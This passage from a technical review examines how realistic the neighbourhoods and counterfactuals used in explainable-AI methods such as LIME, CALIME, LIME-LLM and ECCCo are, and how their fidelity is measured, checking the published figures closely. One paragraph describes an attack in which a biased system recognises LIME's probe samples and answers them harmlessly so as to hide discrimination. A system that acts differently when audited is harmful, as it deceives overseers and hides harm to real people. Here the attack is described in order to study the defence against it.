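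Generated images can have similar giveaways. In 2016, Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested pictures of bedrooms and faces from generative adversarial networks. Tests on raw pixels separated real from generated images almost perfectly, however good the images looked, because the generators left faint checkerboard patterns. The tests couldn't distinguish better generators from worse ones until the researchers replaced the pixels with features from a network trained on natural photographs.

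Larger samples make this problem worse, because the test becomes more likely to detect a difference even though the synthetic data are no less realistic. Suppose a classifier can identify 51 per cent of records correctly, slightly more than it would by guessing. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a test at the 5 per cent level would detect the difference between real and synthetic data 7 per cent of the time with 100 test records, 64 per cent of the time with 10,000 and 99 per cent of the time with 40,000.

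The classifier's AUC or accuracy is therefore more informative than whether a test rejects the null hypothesis. Both should be close to 0.5 when the classifier compares two separate sets of real records.

A score of 0.5 doesn't rule out copying, because a set of copied training records would pass the test as long as each copy appeared only once. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that a large enough generated set would reveal the copying, because some records would repeat in it but not in the real test data.

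### The 2019 tests of LIME's samples

In 2019, Rahnama and Boström used a statistical test based on MMD to compare LIME's newsgroup samples with real posts. Each comparison used n samples and the n nearest training posts. Their model was trained on 1,079 posts to distinguish atheism from Christianity. They also tested LIME on images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Finding the nearest images would have taken too much computation, so they compared LIME's samples for each image with random images from the class the model predicted.

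They also ran the test on the model's outputs for the two sets. The table shows how often each test found a difference at the 5 per cent level.

| n | Posts | Outputs for posts | Images | Outputs for images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 33% | 43% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 99% | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
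| 200 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first figure is 417 of 717 posts, which the paper reports as 57 per cent. The results for n = 2 deserve little weight. Four posts can form two pairs in only three ways, so an exact test comparing the observed pairing with the alternatives cannot produce a p-value below one third.

The threshold in the paper's appendix doesn't explain these rejections either. According to that threshold, the test rejects only when

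MMD ≥ √(2K/n) · (1 + √(2 ln(1/α)))

where K is the kernel's largest possible value and α is the significance level. If the kernel is never negative, MMD cannot exceed √(2K). At the 5 per cent level, the test then needs at least 12 records in each set before it can reject anything. The rejections at 2, 5 and 10 must therefore come from a different threshold. The results for larger sets don't have this problem.

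Rahnama and Boström also reported that the divergence grew with sample size. On images, the average MMD rose from 6.56 at n = 50 to 65.32 at n = 500, almost exactly in proportion to n (MMD divided by n is 0.13 in both cases). They probably used a test statistic that includes n as a factor, which would explain the increase. On text, MMD divided by n fell from 0.28 at n = 10 to 0.17 at n = 500.

The shift in outputs is harder to interpret as a fault. LIME deletes words to identify which ones affect the prediction, and it can do this only if the outputs change. For images, the comparison set was photographs from the predicted class, and an accurate model should give that class a high probability for them. Greying out half of a dog would likely lower the probability of "dog".

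The study's evidence that these shifts reduce fidelity is weak. Rahnama and Boström measured fidelity as 1/(|f(x) − g(x)| + 1), where f is the model and g the surrogate. This ranges from 0.5 to 1 when f and g output probabilities. They considered the average fidelity on text hardly better than random, and found it even lower on images. They describe the correlation between shift and fidelity as negative only "in certain cases", and they give no coefficient. Because their MMD values rise with the sample size n, any correlation that pools results from different sample sizes could also reflect differences in n.

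### Could deleted words ever pass?

LIME's text samples would almost certainly have failed this test, because they are all copies of the same post with words removed. A classifier could separate them from real texts almost perfectly by labeling a text as real if it contains any word that is not in the original post.

The test also couldn't detect what makes the samples read badly, because the model recorded only how often each of 19,666 words appeared in a post, not their order. It would represent "the never dull" and "never the dull" identically. A rejection rate of 100 per cent therefore shows that the sets differ, but not that the deletions produced broken text.

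A fairer test would take one LIME sample from each of many posts and compare these samples with other real posts, so that both sets cover many subjects and vocabularies. Samples made by deleting words could probably still be told apart from real posts, because they would be much shorter and would often lack common words such as "the". But those differences would at least result from the deletions rather than from taking every sample from the same post.

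Rahnama and Boström suggest sampling real training records near the case instead of perturbing it. Such a neighbourhood would pass their test almost by definition, since the test would compare it with other real records. But it would contain few examples for an unusual case, and the records might differ from the case in many ways at once.

### The detection metric in CALIME

Cinquini and Guidotti included a classifier test in their evaluation of CALIME, their version of LIME that respects causal links between columns. They trained two detectors, a logistic regression and a support vector machine, to separate real from synthetic records, and reported an average detection metric (ADM). They define the metric as one minus the average AUC, but treat lower values as better.

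Those two statements conflict. A detector that always succeeds has an AUC of 1, and one minus the AUC is then 0, so the printed definition would give the least realistic data the lowest value.

The reported values, which range from 0.244 to 0.675, don't fit the definition either. A value of 0.675, for LIME on a red-wine dataset, would imply an AUC of 0.325. The detectors would then have ranked the records in the wrong order about two thirds of the time, which is unlikely to happen by chance except in very small samples.

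The paper cites the Synthetic Data Vault, a set of open-source tools for generating tables, as the source of the metric. According to its documentation page, SDV's *Detection*, the formula is

score = 1 − (2 · max(AUC, 0.5) − 1)

The score is 1 if the detector cannot separate the two sets and 0 if it always can. DataCebo's *Metrics for Synthetic Data Generation Projects*, the August 2022 page for the software library, lists higher scores as the goal for the logistic and support-vector versions. Other libraries use different conventions. Syndat, for example, reports the AUC itself.

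The table shows what the highest and lowest CALIME values would mean under four possible definitions.

| Definition | Better direction | AUC implied by 0.675 | AUC implied by 0.244 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − AUC, as printed | higher, up to 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| AUC | lower, down to 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| SDV score | higher | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 1 − SDV score | lower | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The first two definitions are unlikely because each requires an AUC far below 0.5. The other two give possible values. LIME's ADM is higher than CALIME's on all four datasets in the comparison. CALIME's samples are therefore more realistic on each dataset if the paper reports one minus the SDV score, but LIME's are more realistic if it reports the SDV score itself.

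The paper's own reading supports the first interpretation, but the shuffled-column example is a reason to take the second seriously. LIME's default samples roughly preserve each column's distribution, so a logistic detector without interaction terms would not easily identify them. CALIME changes only some columns and keeps its samples closer to the case, so a detector might separate them from the full dataset more easily. LIME could then get the better SDV score even though it ignores the links between columns.

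The paper's statistical metric has the same conflict. It includes 1 − D, where D is the KS statistic. This term equals 1 when two columns have identical distributions, yet the paper again treats lower values as better.

The README for Cinquini and Guidotti's *CALIME* code covers installation and citation but doesn't define either metric. Inspecting or rerunning the evaluation code would show which formula produced the numbers. Until someone does this, neither metric is good evidence for or against CALIME. The paper's average minimum distance isn't ambiguous in this way.

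## Realistic neighbourhoods and the fidelity of local surrogates

A surrogate is only useful if it reproduces the model's outputs near the case being explained, and several groups have tried to improve this fidelity by making the neighbourhood more realistic. Cinquini and Guidotti report that their method, CALIME, produces surrogates with higher fidelity than LIME's. Most of their results support this, but they scored each method on its own samples, so we can't tell whether realism caused the improvement.

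### How CALIME generates a neighbourhood

CALIME keeps LIME's closeness weights and Lasso regression, and changes only how the samples are made.

1. A causal-discovery algorithm infers a graph from real records, with arrows running from causes to effects. It treats each effect as a nonlinear function of its causes plus noise. It assumes that there are no hidden common causes, no selection bias and no feedback loops.
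2. CALIME fits a distribution to each root column, meaning a column with no causes in the graph. For every other column, it trains a regression model that predicts the column from its causes.
3. To make a sample, it copies the case, picks some root columns at random and draws new values for them.
4. It recalculates the columns whose causes have changed. The rest keep the values of the original case.

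Suppose the graph for the toy data has one arrow, from age to education. A linear regression on the five real people gives education = 0.6 + 0.8 × age. If CALIME explains A and draws an age of 3, education becomes 3, which gives P. An age of 5 gives an education of 4.6. Q cannot occur, because education changes only when age does.

As published, the method uses the regression's prediction without adding noise, so every sample with a new age lies exactly on the regression line. If the model scores people by education alone, a surrogate that uses only age will still reproduce its outputs perfectly on those samples, with an R² of 1. Fidelity scores therefore can't show that the explanation names the wrong column.

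CALIME works only with continuous columns. Its developers report that it takes about ten times as long to run as LIME, and the ratio was far higher in a later test.

### Sampling from a GAN or from clusters

Cinquini and Guidotti compared CALIME with two earlier methods that also replace LIME's random samples. The first, which they call F-LIME, comes from *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (Saito, Capel and colleagues, 2020) and trains a GAN on the real table. The generator produces records that share the case's categories, such as sex or race, and the discriminator then discards those that look unrealistic. The GAN can pick up links between columns, but nothing guarantees that its samples respect them.

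Saito and colleagues wanted to defend LIME against a known attack, not to raise its fidelity. In the attack, a dishonest developer trains a classifier to recognise LIME's samples. The deployed system then discriminates against real people but gives harmless answers to anything that looks like a LIME query. In the 2020 tests on COMPAS, a reoffending dataset, the biased system used only race. LIME never ranked race as the most important column, whereas the version of LIME with a GAN and filtering did so in 99.94 per cent of explanations. That figure fell to 84 per cent when the attacker had access to the GAN. Realistic samples clearly help here, because the system was built to behave differently on inputs that don't resemble real data.

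On ordinary models the gain was small. Saito's group measured precision, the share of records meeting an explanation's conditions that receive the same prediction as the case being explained. The GAN version scored 73 per cent against LIME's 71 on COMPAS and 78 against 75 on German credit data, but it did worse on US community crime data, with 81 against 83.

DLIME (Zafar and Khan, 2019) uses no synthetic records. It groups the training records by hierarchical clustering, finds the cluster that contains the nearest neighbour of the case being explained, and fits a linear model to the records in that cluster. These records are not necessarily close to the case, because all three of the medical datasets tested split into two clusters, so a "neighbourhood" could contain half the training data. Zafar and Khan wanted explanations that stay the same across repeated runs, and did not test fidelity.

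### What the CALIME experiment found

Cinquini and Guidotti used five datasets with only continuous columns: banknote, statlog (image segments), magic (simulated gamma rays), wdbc (breast-cancer cells) and wine-red. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each, and explained 100 records per dataset, or 154 for wine-red. They scored plausibility in four ways:

- the average minimum distance (AMD) to real records
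- an outlier score that combines the local outlier factor, angle-based detection and an isolation forest
- a statistical score that compares distributions
- a detection score from classifiers trained to recognise synthetic records

They measured fidelity by R². The table gives the results for two datasets but omits the detection score, because its definition contradicts their interpretation of it. The statistical score has a similar problem, so the table uses their interpretation, that lower values are better.

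| Dataset | Method | AMD (lower is better) | Outlier score (lower is better) | Statistical score (lower is better) | R² (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | LIME | 0.188 | 459 | 0.409 | 0.657 |
| Banknote | CALIME | 0.085 | 236 | 0.346 | 0.661 |
| Banknote | F-LIME | 0.109 | 428 | 0.336 | 0.643 |
| Banknote | D-LIME | 0.193 | 672 | 0.360 | 0.608 |
| Wine-red | LIME | 0.234 | 471 | 0.518 | 0.489 |
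| Wine-red | CALIME | 0.092 | 380 | 0.287 | 0.683 |
| Wine-red | F-LIME | 0.213 | 400 | 0.106 | 0.625 |
| Wine-red | D-LIME | 0.207 | 293 | 0.173 | 0.611 |

CALIME has the lowest AMD and the highest R² on these two datasets, and also on statlog and wdbc. Its lead over LIME in R² ranges from 0.004 on banknote to 0.194 on wine-red. CALIME does not always lead on the other scores. On wine-red, D-LIME has the fewest outliers and F-LIME has the best statistical score.

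According to the paper's summary, every alternative performed better than LIME, but the banknote results contradict this. On that dataset, D-LIME was worse than LIME on distance, outliers and R². F-LIME's samples were much closer to real records than LIME's, but its fidelity was slightly lower, as measured by R².

D-LIME's distances are also odd because its samples are real training records, so their distance to the training data should be zero. The evaluation may have compared them with a different set of real records. If so, D-LIME's values are typical distances for real records, and on these two datasets CALIME's samples lie less than half as far from the data as real banknotes or red wines do. That would indicate that CALIME's samples crowd into dense areas, not that they are more realistic than real data.

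The paper's fidelity plots show LIME ahead of CALIME for the neural network on wdbc with explanations of 30 columns, with an R² of 0.44 against 0.41. The paper's table, however, puts CALIME ahead on wdbc, at 0.726 against 0.650. The table can't be a simple average of the two models at 30 columns, because CALIME's R² for the random forest would then have to be 1.04, and R² cannot exceed 1. Which method appears better on this dataset therefore depends on the settings.

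### Why R² depends on the neighbourhood

R² compares a surrogate's errors with the variation in the model's outputs, and both depend on the samples. Cinquini and Guidotti computed each method's R² on that method's own neighbourhood. They describe CALIME's neighbourhood as "closer and more condensed" than LIME's, and this difference alone can raise R².

Suppose the model is f(x) = x² and the case is x = 1. A method draws samples uniformly between 1 − h and 1 + h, so h sets how wide the neighbourhood is. If u is the difference between a sample and the case, then f = 1 + 2u + u². The samples are symmetric around the case, so u² is uncorrelated with u, and the best straight line has a slope of 2 for every h. The line accounts for a variance of 4h²/3 and misses a variance of h⁴/5 − h⁴/9, or 4h⁴/45. This gives

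R² = (4h²/3) / (4h²/3 + 4h⁴/45) = 1 / (1 + h²/15)

R² is 0.94 at h = 1 and 0.63 at h = 3. The slope is 2 in both cases, so the explanation is the same, but the narrower neighbourhood makes it look much more faithful. In this example, narrowing the samples by a third would raise R² from 0.489 to 0.683, which equals CALIME's entire gain on wine-red.

Narrowing the neighbourhood doesn't always raise R². For the case x = 0, the best line is flat and R² is 0 for every h, even though the line's errors shrink towards zero as h does. A surrogate can therefore be almost exactly right and still have a low R² if the model's output hardly changes across the neighbourhood.

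Fitting and scoring on the same samples also adds bias, because a linear model can fit the quirks of a small sample. In the toy data, clustering would put A, B and C in one group and D and E in the other. To explain A, D-LIME would fit two coefficients and an intercept to three people, so least squares would achieve an R² of 1 whatever the model predicted. On wdbc, a cluster with half of the 328 training records would contain 164, and least squares with 30 columns would have an expected R² of 0.18 even if the outputs were random. With LIME's 5,000 samples, that expected R² would be 0.006.

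Before CALIME, *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) had shown how a surrogate's fidelity trades off against its "coverage", the size of the region it must fit. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) argues that the choice of neighbourhood determines what an explanation means. On that view, CALIME and LIME describe the model's behaviour over different groups of people, so their R² values measure different things.

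### What a fair comparison would need

A fairer test would score every surrogate on the same real records. For a case x with surrogate gₓ, one could calculate

error(x) = (1/k) · Σ |f(xⱼ) − gₓ(xⱼ)|, over the k real records xⱼ nearest to x

No method should have used the records to generate samples or fit its surrogate. All surrogates should explain the same model and use the same number of columns. Several values of k are necessary because a method might do well close to the case and badly further out. When all methods are evaluated on the same records, R² is acceptable too, since the model's outputs vary by the same amount for every method.

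Even this test would measure the surrogate's predictions instead of its explanation. In the x² example, the surrogate fitted with h = 1 is wrong by 0.08 at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, while the one fitted with h = 3 is wrong by 2.75 at both points. This difference comes entirely from the intercept, which a reader of the explanation never uses. Comparing the surrogate's predicted change from the case, gₓ(xⱼ) − gₓ(x), with the model's actual change would remove the difference.

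Some published measures contain parts of such a test. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) measures a surrogate's fidelity within a fixed radius of the case. On a two-column dataset shaped like two half-moons, LIME's fidelity was much worse at small radii than across the whole dataset, because its wide neighbourhood had made it fit global patterns. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) compares methods by their average error on 50,000 samples within a common radius. But those samples are synthetic, so the test cannot show whether a surrogate is accurate for real people.

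*ExplainReduce* (2025) applies each local model to the nearest neighbours of its own case and averages the loss. This is almost exactly the right formula, though the paper calls the result "instability".

*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a full comparison and tests both random and realistic neighbourhoods. Its "generalized infidelity" measures the error on a test record of surrogates built for that record's real neighbours. The paper's own method, LINEX, fits a linear model to several neighbourhoods at once and tends to drop columns whose effect changes sign nearby. With random perturbations, its explanations were much better than LIME's and in some cases comparable to those of methods that use realistic samples, which suggests that a better fitting procedure can sometimes make up for unrealistic data. However, most of the improvement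 was in consistency between similar cases, and LINEX's basic fidelity was similar to LIME's.

### An independent test of CALIME

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares CALIME and LIME on six datasets, with three kinds of neural network for each. CALIME's average R² was 0.612, against 0.502 for LIME. But CALIME won only 9 of the 18 comparisons, all on the breast-cancer, mushroom and forest-cover data. On the credit, income and car data, it lost 8 and tied 1.

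The breast-cancer data appear to be the same as wdbc, with 569 records and 30 continuous columns. CALIME's R² on these data was between 0.88 and 0.91 for the three networks, and LIME's was between 0.24 and 0.50. Cinquini and Guidotti had found LIME slightly ahead for a neural network on these data. The two groups used different networks and settings, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

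Khadka and colleagues scored surrogates on samples that they had not used for fitting, which removes one bias. But they drew each method's test samples from that method's own neighbourhood, so the main confound remains, including in the results for their own method, ABLE.

ABLE is not designed to generate realistic samples. It adds slight noise to the case, then uses an adversarial attack to find a small change that flips the model's prediction, and a second attack to flip it back. Each resulting pair straddles the model's decision boundary, and ABLE fits its surrogate to these pairs. Its best version had an average R² of 0.906, far above CALIME's. Part of that lead probably comes from an easier test, which weakens the evidence that samples near the decision boundary matter more for fidelity than samples that resemble real data. Khadka's group tested ABLE in a very small neighbourhood, with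 a radius of 0.2 after scaling each column to a standard deviation of 1, and ABLE's own R² fell from 0.908 to 0.890 as the radius grew from 0.2 to 1.

In these tests, CALIME had higher fidelity than LIME on half the datasets, but it took several hundred times as long to run. Each explanation took 52 to 65 seconds with CALIME and 0.1 to 0.2 seconds with LIME.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) still measures fidelity by R² on data generated around the case. In their 2025 survey, Knab and colleagues found no agreed standard for evaluating LIME variants. Half of the methods they reviewed had no available code, many studies compared a new method only with standard LIME, and researchers often chose metrics that confirmed their claims.

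### Fluent text and human rationales

*LIME-LLM*, the 2026 method that rewrites text instead of deleting words, seems to offer stronger evidence for realism, with scores 34 to 135 per cent above LIME's. For each explanation, a language model produces 20 variants of the text, keeping some words unchanged and replacing the others with fluent alternatives. Half of the variants should preserve the original label, and half should change it.

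The paper describes its gains as improvements in fidelity, but it doesn't compare the surrogates with the outputs of the model being explained, a BERT text classifier. Its ROC-AUC measures plausibility, meaning agreement with human reasons. Annotators marked the words that justify the label in 150 texts, and the score is the probability that a method ranks a marked word above an unmarked one. A classifier might rely on a word that no annotator would mark, and an explanation that correctly identified that word would score lower.

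| Method | SST-2 (sentiment) | HateXplain (toxicity) | CoLA (grammar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LIME, ranking reversed | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.745 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Random ranking would score 0.5, so LIME did worse than chance on two of the three datasets. Reversing its rankings would give the scores in the second row, which are higher than LIME-LLM's on both of those datasets. The largest reported gain, 135 per cent on CoLA, therefore reflects LIME's low score more than LIME-LLM's performance, since LIME-LLM's 0.598 is only modestly above chance.

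The paper attributes LIME's poor results to broken text, but SHAP also deletes words and scored above 0.5 on every dataset. Another possible cause is that the evaluation used LIME's coefficients for the wrong class. If it used those for "acceptable" on CoLA, where every test sentence was unacceptable, the words that made a sentence wrong would rank last. The same mistake would largely cancel out on SST-2, which had equal numbers of positive and negative texts, and LIME's score there is close to 0.5. The published scores fit this explanation but cannot confirm it.

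Fluency alone did not produce good scores either. LLiMe, which uses a language model to generate free paraphrases, did worse than LIME on SST-2. *LIME-LLM* attributes this to paraphrases changing many things at once, which makes it impossible to identify from the surrogate which change mattered.

LIME-LLM has another advantage that is unrelated to realistic samples. It preferentially replaces words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and its developers refined the prompts on texts with marked rationales. Both steps could make its explanations agree more with human judgement without making them more faithful to the classifier. A test of fidelity would check how well each surrogate predicts BERT's outputs for new, fluent edits of the same text.

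### Neighbourhoods built from domain rules

Experts can also write down what makes a record realistic, instead of leaving an algorithm to infer it. *Integrating Human Knowledge for Explainable AI* (Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to two prediction tasks. One model predicted the level of COVID-19 in Spanish provinces from infections and travel in the preceding weeks. The other classified the movements of fishing vessels, for example as trawling or anchored.

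For COVID-19, the researchers estimated how often each weekly level follows another, and used those probabilities to avoid abrupt jumps. For vessels, they required the minimum speed to be no higher than the lower quartile, the lower quartile no higher than the median, and so on. They also had language models write generators from descriptions of each domain. They then passed the samples to LORE, which fits a small decision tree instead of a linear surrogate and turns the tree into rules.

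The table compares some of the generators. Energy distance, like MMD, measures how far a neighbourhood is from the training data, so a lower value means the two are more alike. The last column gives the number of leaves, or end points, in the tree for one example from each task.

| Task | Generator | Mean distance from case | Energy distance | MMD | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vessels | Random | 119.1 | 111.9 | 0.018 | 153 |
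| Vessels | Domain rules | 2.2 | 13.6 | 0.040 | 3 |
| Vessels | Language model | 11.9 | 8.1 | 0.008 | 5 |
| COVID-19 | Random | 6.3 | 0.4 | 0.005 | 136 |
| COVID-19 | Domain rules | 6.6 | 1.7 | 0.020 | 2 |
| COVID-19 | Language model | 6.5 | 2.0 | 0.025 | 5 |

Cappuccio and colleagues conclude that the domain-informed neighbourhoods align better with the training data. By MMD, however, the random generator's neighbourhoods are closer to the training data than the domain-informed ones on both tasks, and on COVID-19 they are also closer by energy distance. This is partly because the comparison uses the whole training set, which penalises a neighbourhood for staying near one case. The paper's charts of individual columns do support its conclusion, since the random generator spread its values evenly over ranges that real records rarely fill.

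The researchers expected better neighbourhoods to give more accurate and meaningful explanations, but report that this hypothesis "was not confirmed". They found the rules from every generator inadequate. One rule predicted a high level of COVID-19 merely because two earlier weeks had not been at certain levels. They attribute this to LORE, which searches for the fewest conditions that separate the classes and ignores how the columns depend on one another.

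The paper doesn't report how often the small trees agree with the model, so their size is not evidence of higher fidelity. If nearly all the samples in a narrow neighbourhood receive the same prediction, two leaves may be enough to fit them. The tree sizes also conflict with the published rules. The COVID-19 tree from the domain rules is one level deep, so its rule can have only one condition, but the published rule has eight. The shortest rule in that comparison, with five conditions, came from a neighbourhood of real training records.

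## Whether an explanation should follow the data or the model

A realistic synthetic instance can still give a false impression of the model. In the toy loan model, where the score equals education, A could get approved by becoming like D, a real person who is both older and better educated, or like Q, who differs from A only in education. Someone comparing A with D might conclude that age affects the decision. Comparing A with Q isolates the feature the model uses, even though Q is implausible.

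Fidelity is no basis for choosing between following the data and following the model, because every valid counterfactual has full fidelity. Altmeyer and colleagues show this with three methods that each altered an image of a handwritten 9 until a classifier labelled it a 7. The classifier, a simple neural network with a test accuracy above 90 per cent, gave all three altered images a high probability of being a 7. The image from Wachter's method was almost indistinguishable from the original 9, the one from Schut and colleagues' method was something like an adversarial example, and the one from REVISE looked much more like a 7.

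REVISE, which Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2019, produces realistic counterfactuals by searching the compressed codes of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate records like the real ones. The result therefore depends on the autoencoder as well as the classifier. An almost unchanged 9 that the classifier labels a 7 is a poor picture of a 7, but it shows that tiny changes can fool the classifier, which REVISE's image does not show. *Looking in the mirror* (2025), which presents a counterfactual method for images, criticizes generative approaches in general for the same reason.

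### Faithfulness as a draw from the model's own distribution

For Altmeyer and colleagues, a counterfactual is faithful if it is a draw from the target class's distribution as the model has learned it, instead of the true distribution that defines plausibility:

x′ ~ p_θ(x | y⁺)

Here θ is the model's parameters. An ordinary classifier gives the probability of a class for a given record, and they use its output to derive the probability of a record within a class. They define a record's energy E(x) as minus the logit for the target class, where the logit is the network's raw score before conversion to a probability. Records with lower energy count as more probable, with p_θ(x | y⁺) proportional to exp(−E(x)).

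If we treat the toy model's score as its logit, a record's energy is the negative of its education value. D, Q and R all have an education value of 5, so they are equally probable under the model and equally faithful, although only D is a real person.

To estimate the learned distribution, Altmeyer's group draw samples from it by Langevin dynamics.

1. Start from a random record x₀.
2. Calculate the gradient of the energy, which shows how to change the record so that the target-class logit rises fastest.
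3. Take a step in that direction and add random noise r from a standard normal distribution: xⱼ₊₁ = xⱼ − (ε²/2) · ∇E(xⱼ) + ε · r
4. Repeat many times and keep the final record.

(The paper's formula omits the gradient sign ∇.) The noise keeps each run from settling at a nearby peak of the distribution, so that after many very small steps the final records are spread out in proportion to the model's density.

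In practice the group set the step size and the noise separately. They used 500 steps, multiplied the gradient by 1 and gave the noise a standard deviation of 0.01, whereas the formula requires about 1.4 for steps of that size. Their samples therefore probably cluster around the records that the model scores as most typical of the class, instead of covering the whole distribution.

A model trained only to separate classes may have no sensible distribution to sample from. In the toy model, for example, energy keeps falling as education rises, so each sampling step would add about 1 to education, and 500 steps would produce people with an education of around 500 unless the sampler limited the values. Altmeyer's group also trained joint energy models, which learn to generate records as well as classify them. Training lowers the energy of real records and raises the energy of samples drawn from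 the model, which discourages such extreme values.

A counterfactual's unfaithfulness score is its average distance to these samples. The group's implausibility score is calculated similarly, but uses real records from the target class.

### ECCCo and the California Housing results

The group's own method, ECCCo, adds two penalties to the usual search for a close record with the target prediction. The first is the record's energy. The second is based on conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to find which labels cannot be ruled out for a record. This penalty grows with the number of these labels, so it discourages records the model is uncertain about. A variant called ECCCo+ searches only along the main directions in which the real data vary.

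The table shows the paper's results on the California Housing data, presented at the AAAI conference in 2024. One ensemble consisted of ordinary neural networks and the other of joint energy models. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Implausibility, ordinary | Unfaithfulness, ordinary | Implausibility, energy-trained | Unfaithfulness, energy-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.58 | 3.96 | 0.59 | 1.39 |
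| ECCCo | 1.94 | 3.69 | 0.69 | 1.40 |
| ECCCo+ | 1.20 | 3.88 | 0.60 | 1.28 |
| Wachter | 1.13 | 4.04 | 0.99 | 1.71 |

REVISE's counterfactuals were equally realistic for both ensembles, so they alone would not show that the ensembles differ. ECCCo's were much less realistic for the ordinary ensemble than for the energy-trained one. This supports the group's main claim that ECCCo produces plausible counterfactuals only when the model has learned what real records look like.

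The scores also give a rough check on what the ensembles had learned. By the triangle inequality, the average distance between real records and the model's samples is at least a counterfactual's unfaithfulness minus its implausibility, and at most the sum of the two. That distance is at least 3.38 for the ordinary ensemble, based on REVISE's scores, and at most 1.88 for the energy-trained one, based on ECCCo+'s. The ordinary ensemble's samples were therefore much further from the data on average, whichever counterfactual method one prefers.

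There is weaker evidence that ECCCo describes the ordinary ensemble better than REVISE does. ECCCo's unfaithfulness was only 7 per cent lower than REVISE's, while its implausibility was more than three times as high. Part of the 7 per cent may be circular, because ECCCo lowers a record's energy and the sampler favours low-energy records. Even a perfect draw from the model would not score 0, because the samples are scattered, so 3.69 is hard to judge without a score for fresh samples from the model. On handwritten digits the differences nearly disappeared. For a simple network, all five methods had an unfaithfulness between 0.243 and 0.248.

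Altmeyer and colleagues write that ECCCo improved plausibility substantially over the Wachter method on both highlighted tabular datasets. For the ordinary ensembles, however, ECCCo's counterfactuals were less plausible than Wachter's, with implausibility scores of 1.94 against 1.13 on the housing data and 2.13 against 0.95 on a credit dataset. By their argument this isn't a failure, because a faithful method should produce odd records when the model has learned an odd representation of the class.

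For the ordinary ensemble on the housing data, the energy penalty reduced ECCCo's unfaithfulness much more than the conformal penalty did. Removing the energy penalty raised unfaithfulness from 3.69 to 4.03, while removing the conformal penalty raised it only to 3.70.

The group acknowledge that both scores depend on the choice of distance. They used straight-line distance for tables and structural dissimilarity for digits, and a different choice could change the rankings. The sampler also needs gradients, so the unfaithfulness score cannot be computed for decision trees, which are common in models for tabular data.

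*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* treats realism as part of faithfulness. It calls a counterfactual faithful only if the image is realistic, nearby realistic images also receive the target class, and the change is roughly perpendicular to the model's decision boundary. By that definition, the almost unchanged 9 could be unfaithful even though it exposes a genuine weakness. Two papers that both report faithfulness may therefore use measures that favor opposite properties.

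### Changing the model so that the two agree

If a faithful counterfactual is unrealistic because the model has learned something unrealistic, one remedy is to retrain the model. Altmeyer and three colleagues do this in *Counterfactual Training*. During training they repeatedly generate counterfactuals for the current model and minimise

classification loss + λ₁ · [E(x⁺) − E(x′)] + λ₂ · adversarial loss + λ₃ · penalty on large energies

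where x⁺ is a real record from the target class and x′ is a counterfactual. The term in brackets lowers the energy of the real record and raises that of the counterfactual, so the model comes to treat unrealistic counterfactuals as untypical of the class. As the counterfactuals become more realistic, the two effects cancel out. The adversarial loss reuses counterfactuals from early in the search, when no column has changed much, and trains the model to keep giving them their original label.

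On nine datasets, the experiments compared this training with ordinary training of the same kind of network. The table gives the results for the five real datasets. "Distance" is the average distance to the target class, and "MMD" compares the whole set of counterfactuals with real records.

| Dataset | Reduction in distance | Reduction in MMD | Validity, ordinary | Validity, counterfactual training |
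|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 0.2% | 34% | 99% | 68% |
| California Housing | 10.7% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 10.1% | 50% | 100% | 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10.7% | 25% | 100% | 94% |
| MNIST (digits) | 6.4% | −70% | 100% | 100% |

The changes in distance for Adult and in MMD for MNIST were not statistically significant. Across all nine datasets, distance fell by an average of 15.6 per cent and MMD by an average of 25.3 per cent.

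The plausibility scores cover only valid counterfactuals. On the credit-card data, they leave out 28 per cent of attempts after counterfactual training and none before, so some of the apparent gain could come from excluding the hardest cases. California Housing gives the clearest evidence, because validity stayed at 100 per cent. The ordinary network is also a weak baseline, as the researchers acknowledge. Training with only the energy part of the objective, which resembles the training of a joint energy model, produced most of the improvement in plausibility.

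Results from training models on counterfactuals indirectly support the argument about faithfulness. Training with ECCCo's counterfactuals generally worked best. REVISE's often brought smaller gains and were more likely to make later counterfactuals less plausible. The researchers reason that a model can learn little about its own errors from counterfactuals whose realism comes from a separate autoencoder.

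In the toy data, retraining could have the side effect of making the loan model use age. If the bracketed term compares D with Q, which differ only in age, it favours a model that gives D the higher score. *Counterfactual Training* includes a safeguard for columns that people cannot change, which treats both records as having the same value in a protected column. With age protected, a measure of the model's sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to 0 on the credit-card data but rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on Give Me Some Credit, so a developer would need to check this for each model. An auditor who has to explain a system already in use cannot retrain it.

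### Shapley values and the problem of missing columns

Researchers who use Shapley values have a parallel dispute. Shapley values come from a 1953 formula for dividing a team's earnings among its members, and the software package SHAP made them a standard way to explain predictions. The columns of a record are the team. The formula adds them one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each column with its average effect on the output:

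φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

S is the set of columns added before column i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the columns in S are known. The model needs a value in every column, so calculating v(S) requires filling in the columns outside S. There are two main ways to do this.

- Conditional values draw the missing columns from real records that match the known ones: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
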